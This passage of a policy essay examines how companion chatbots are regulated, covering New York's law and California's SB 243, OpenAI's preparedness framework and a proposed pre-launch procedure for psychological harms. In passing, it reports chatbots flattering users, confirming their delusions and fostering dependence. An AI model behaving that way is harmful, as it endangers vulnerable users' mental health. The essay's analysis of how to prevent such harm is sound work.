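New York and California impose duties directly on operators of companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish their procedure for preventing suicidal content and to send users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. It also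 lets people injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Both laws regulate how a chatbot operates after launch. They don't require a developer to show before launch that a new model won't worsen delusions or dependence, and they give no official the power to delay a release that might.

### One catastrophe or many separate harms

Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, while another is almost certain to contribute to 100 separate suicides. Each has an expected toll of 100 deaths. If the accident involved a biological weapon, OpenAI's framework would bar the release of the first model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, but no published rule would do the same for the second.

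One argument for giving psychological harm equal weight is that a single death matters as much as a death in a catastrophe. The evidence for psychological harm may also be stronger, because a company can observe thousands of conversations but has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Altman seemed to put the two kinds of risk side by side in December 2025, when he advertised for a head of preparedness. He named models' effect on mental health before their growing skill at hacking, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*. The framework that the new head would run excludes effects on mental health.

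There are good reasons, though, to treat a catastrophe differently from psychological harm to users. When harms happen separately, society can learn from them and correct the product, but the first engineered pandemic might leave no chance to do so. A chatbot that fails one suicidal person may help another, so withholding it could also lead to deaths, whereas help with a biological weapon has no comparable benefit. Adults also have a right, within limits, to choose a warm or even flattering companion, but no right to such a weapon.

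A capability threshold would also work badly for psychological harm. Any fluent chatbot can flatter, so every model of the past few years would have crossed it. The harm depends on how a model tends to behave, which can change in an update that adds no new ability. OpenAI's framework covers an update only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and the April 2025 change to GPT-4o's personality is unlikely to have qualified.

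A separate procedure therefore makes more sense than a fourth tracked category, but it needs as much authority over the launch as the tracked categories have. Drug trials find common side effects before approval, and regulators keep collecting reports afterward because a trial with a few thousand patients will miss the rare ones. A developer could similarly set minimum scores before it tests a model, require a named group to approve any exception, and decide in advance how large an increase in bad answers would lead it to withdraw an update.

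Such a procedure should protect adults as well as teenagers, because a 30-year-old with a delusion needs as much protection from a chatbot that confirms it as a 16-year-old does. OpenAI's teen version must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this rule as proof that the company knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. This goes too far because OpenAI also tells Astra not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and adults may reasonably want fewer restrictions.

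For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule might have required OpenAI to postpone the launch if performance on self-harm evaluations declined significantly, until a larger live test ruled out a similar increase in bad answers. OpenAI could have kept the previous model in ChatGPT while it collected the data. Users would then have waited longer for a model that made far fewer factual errors.
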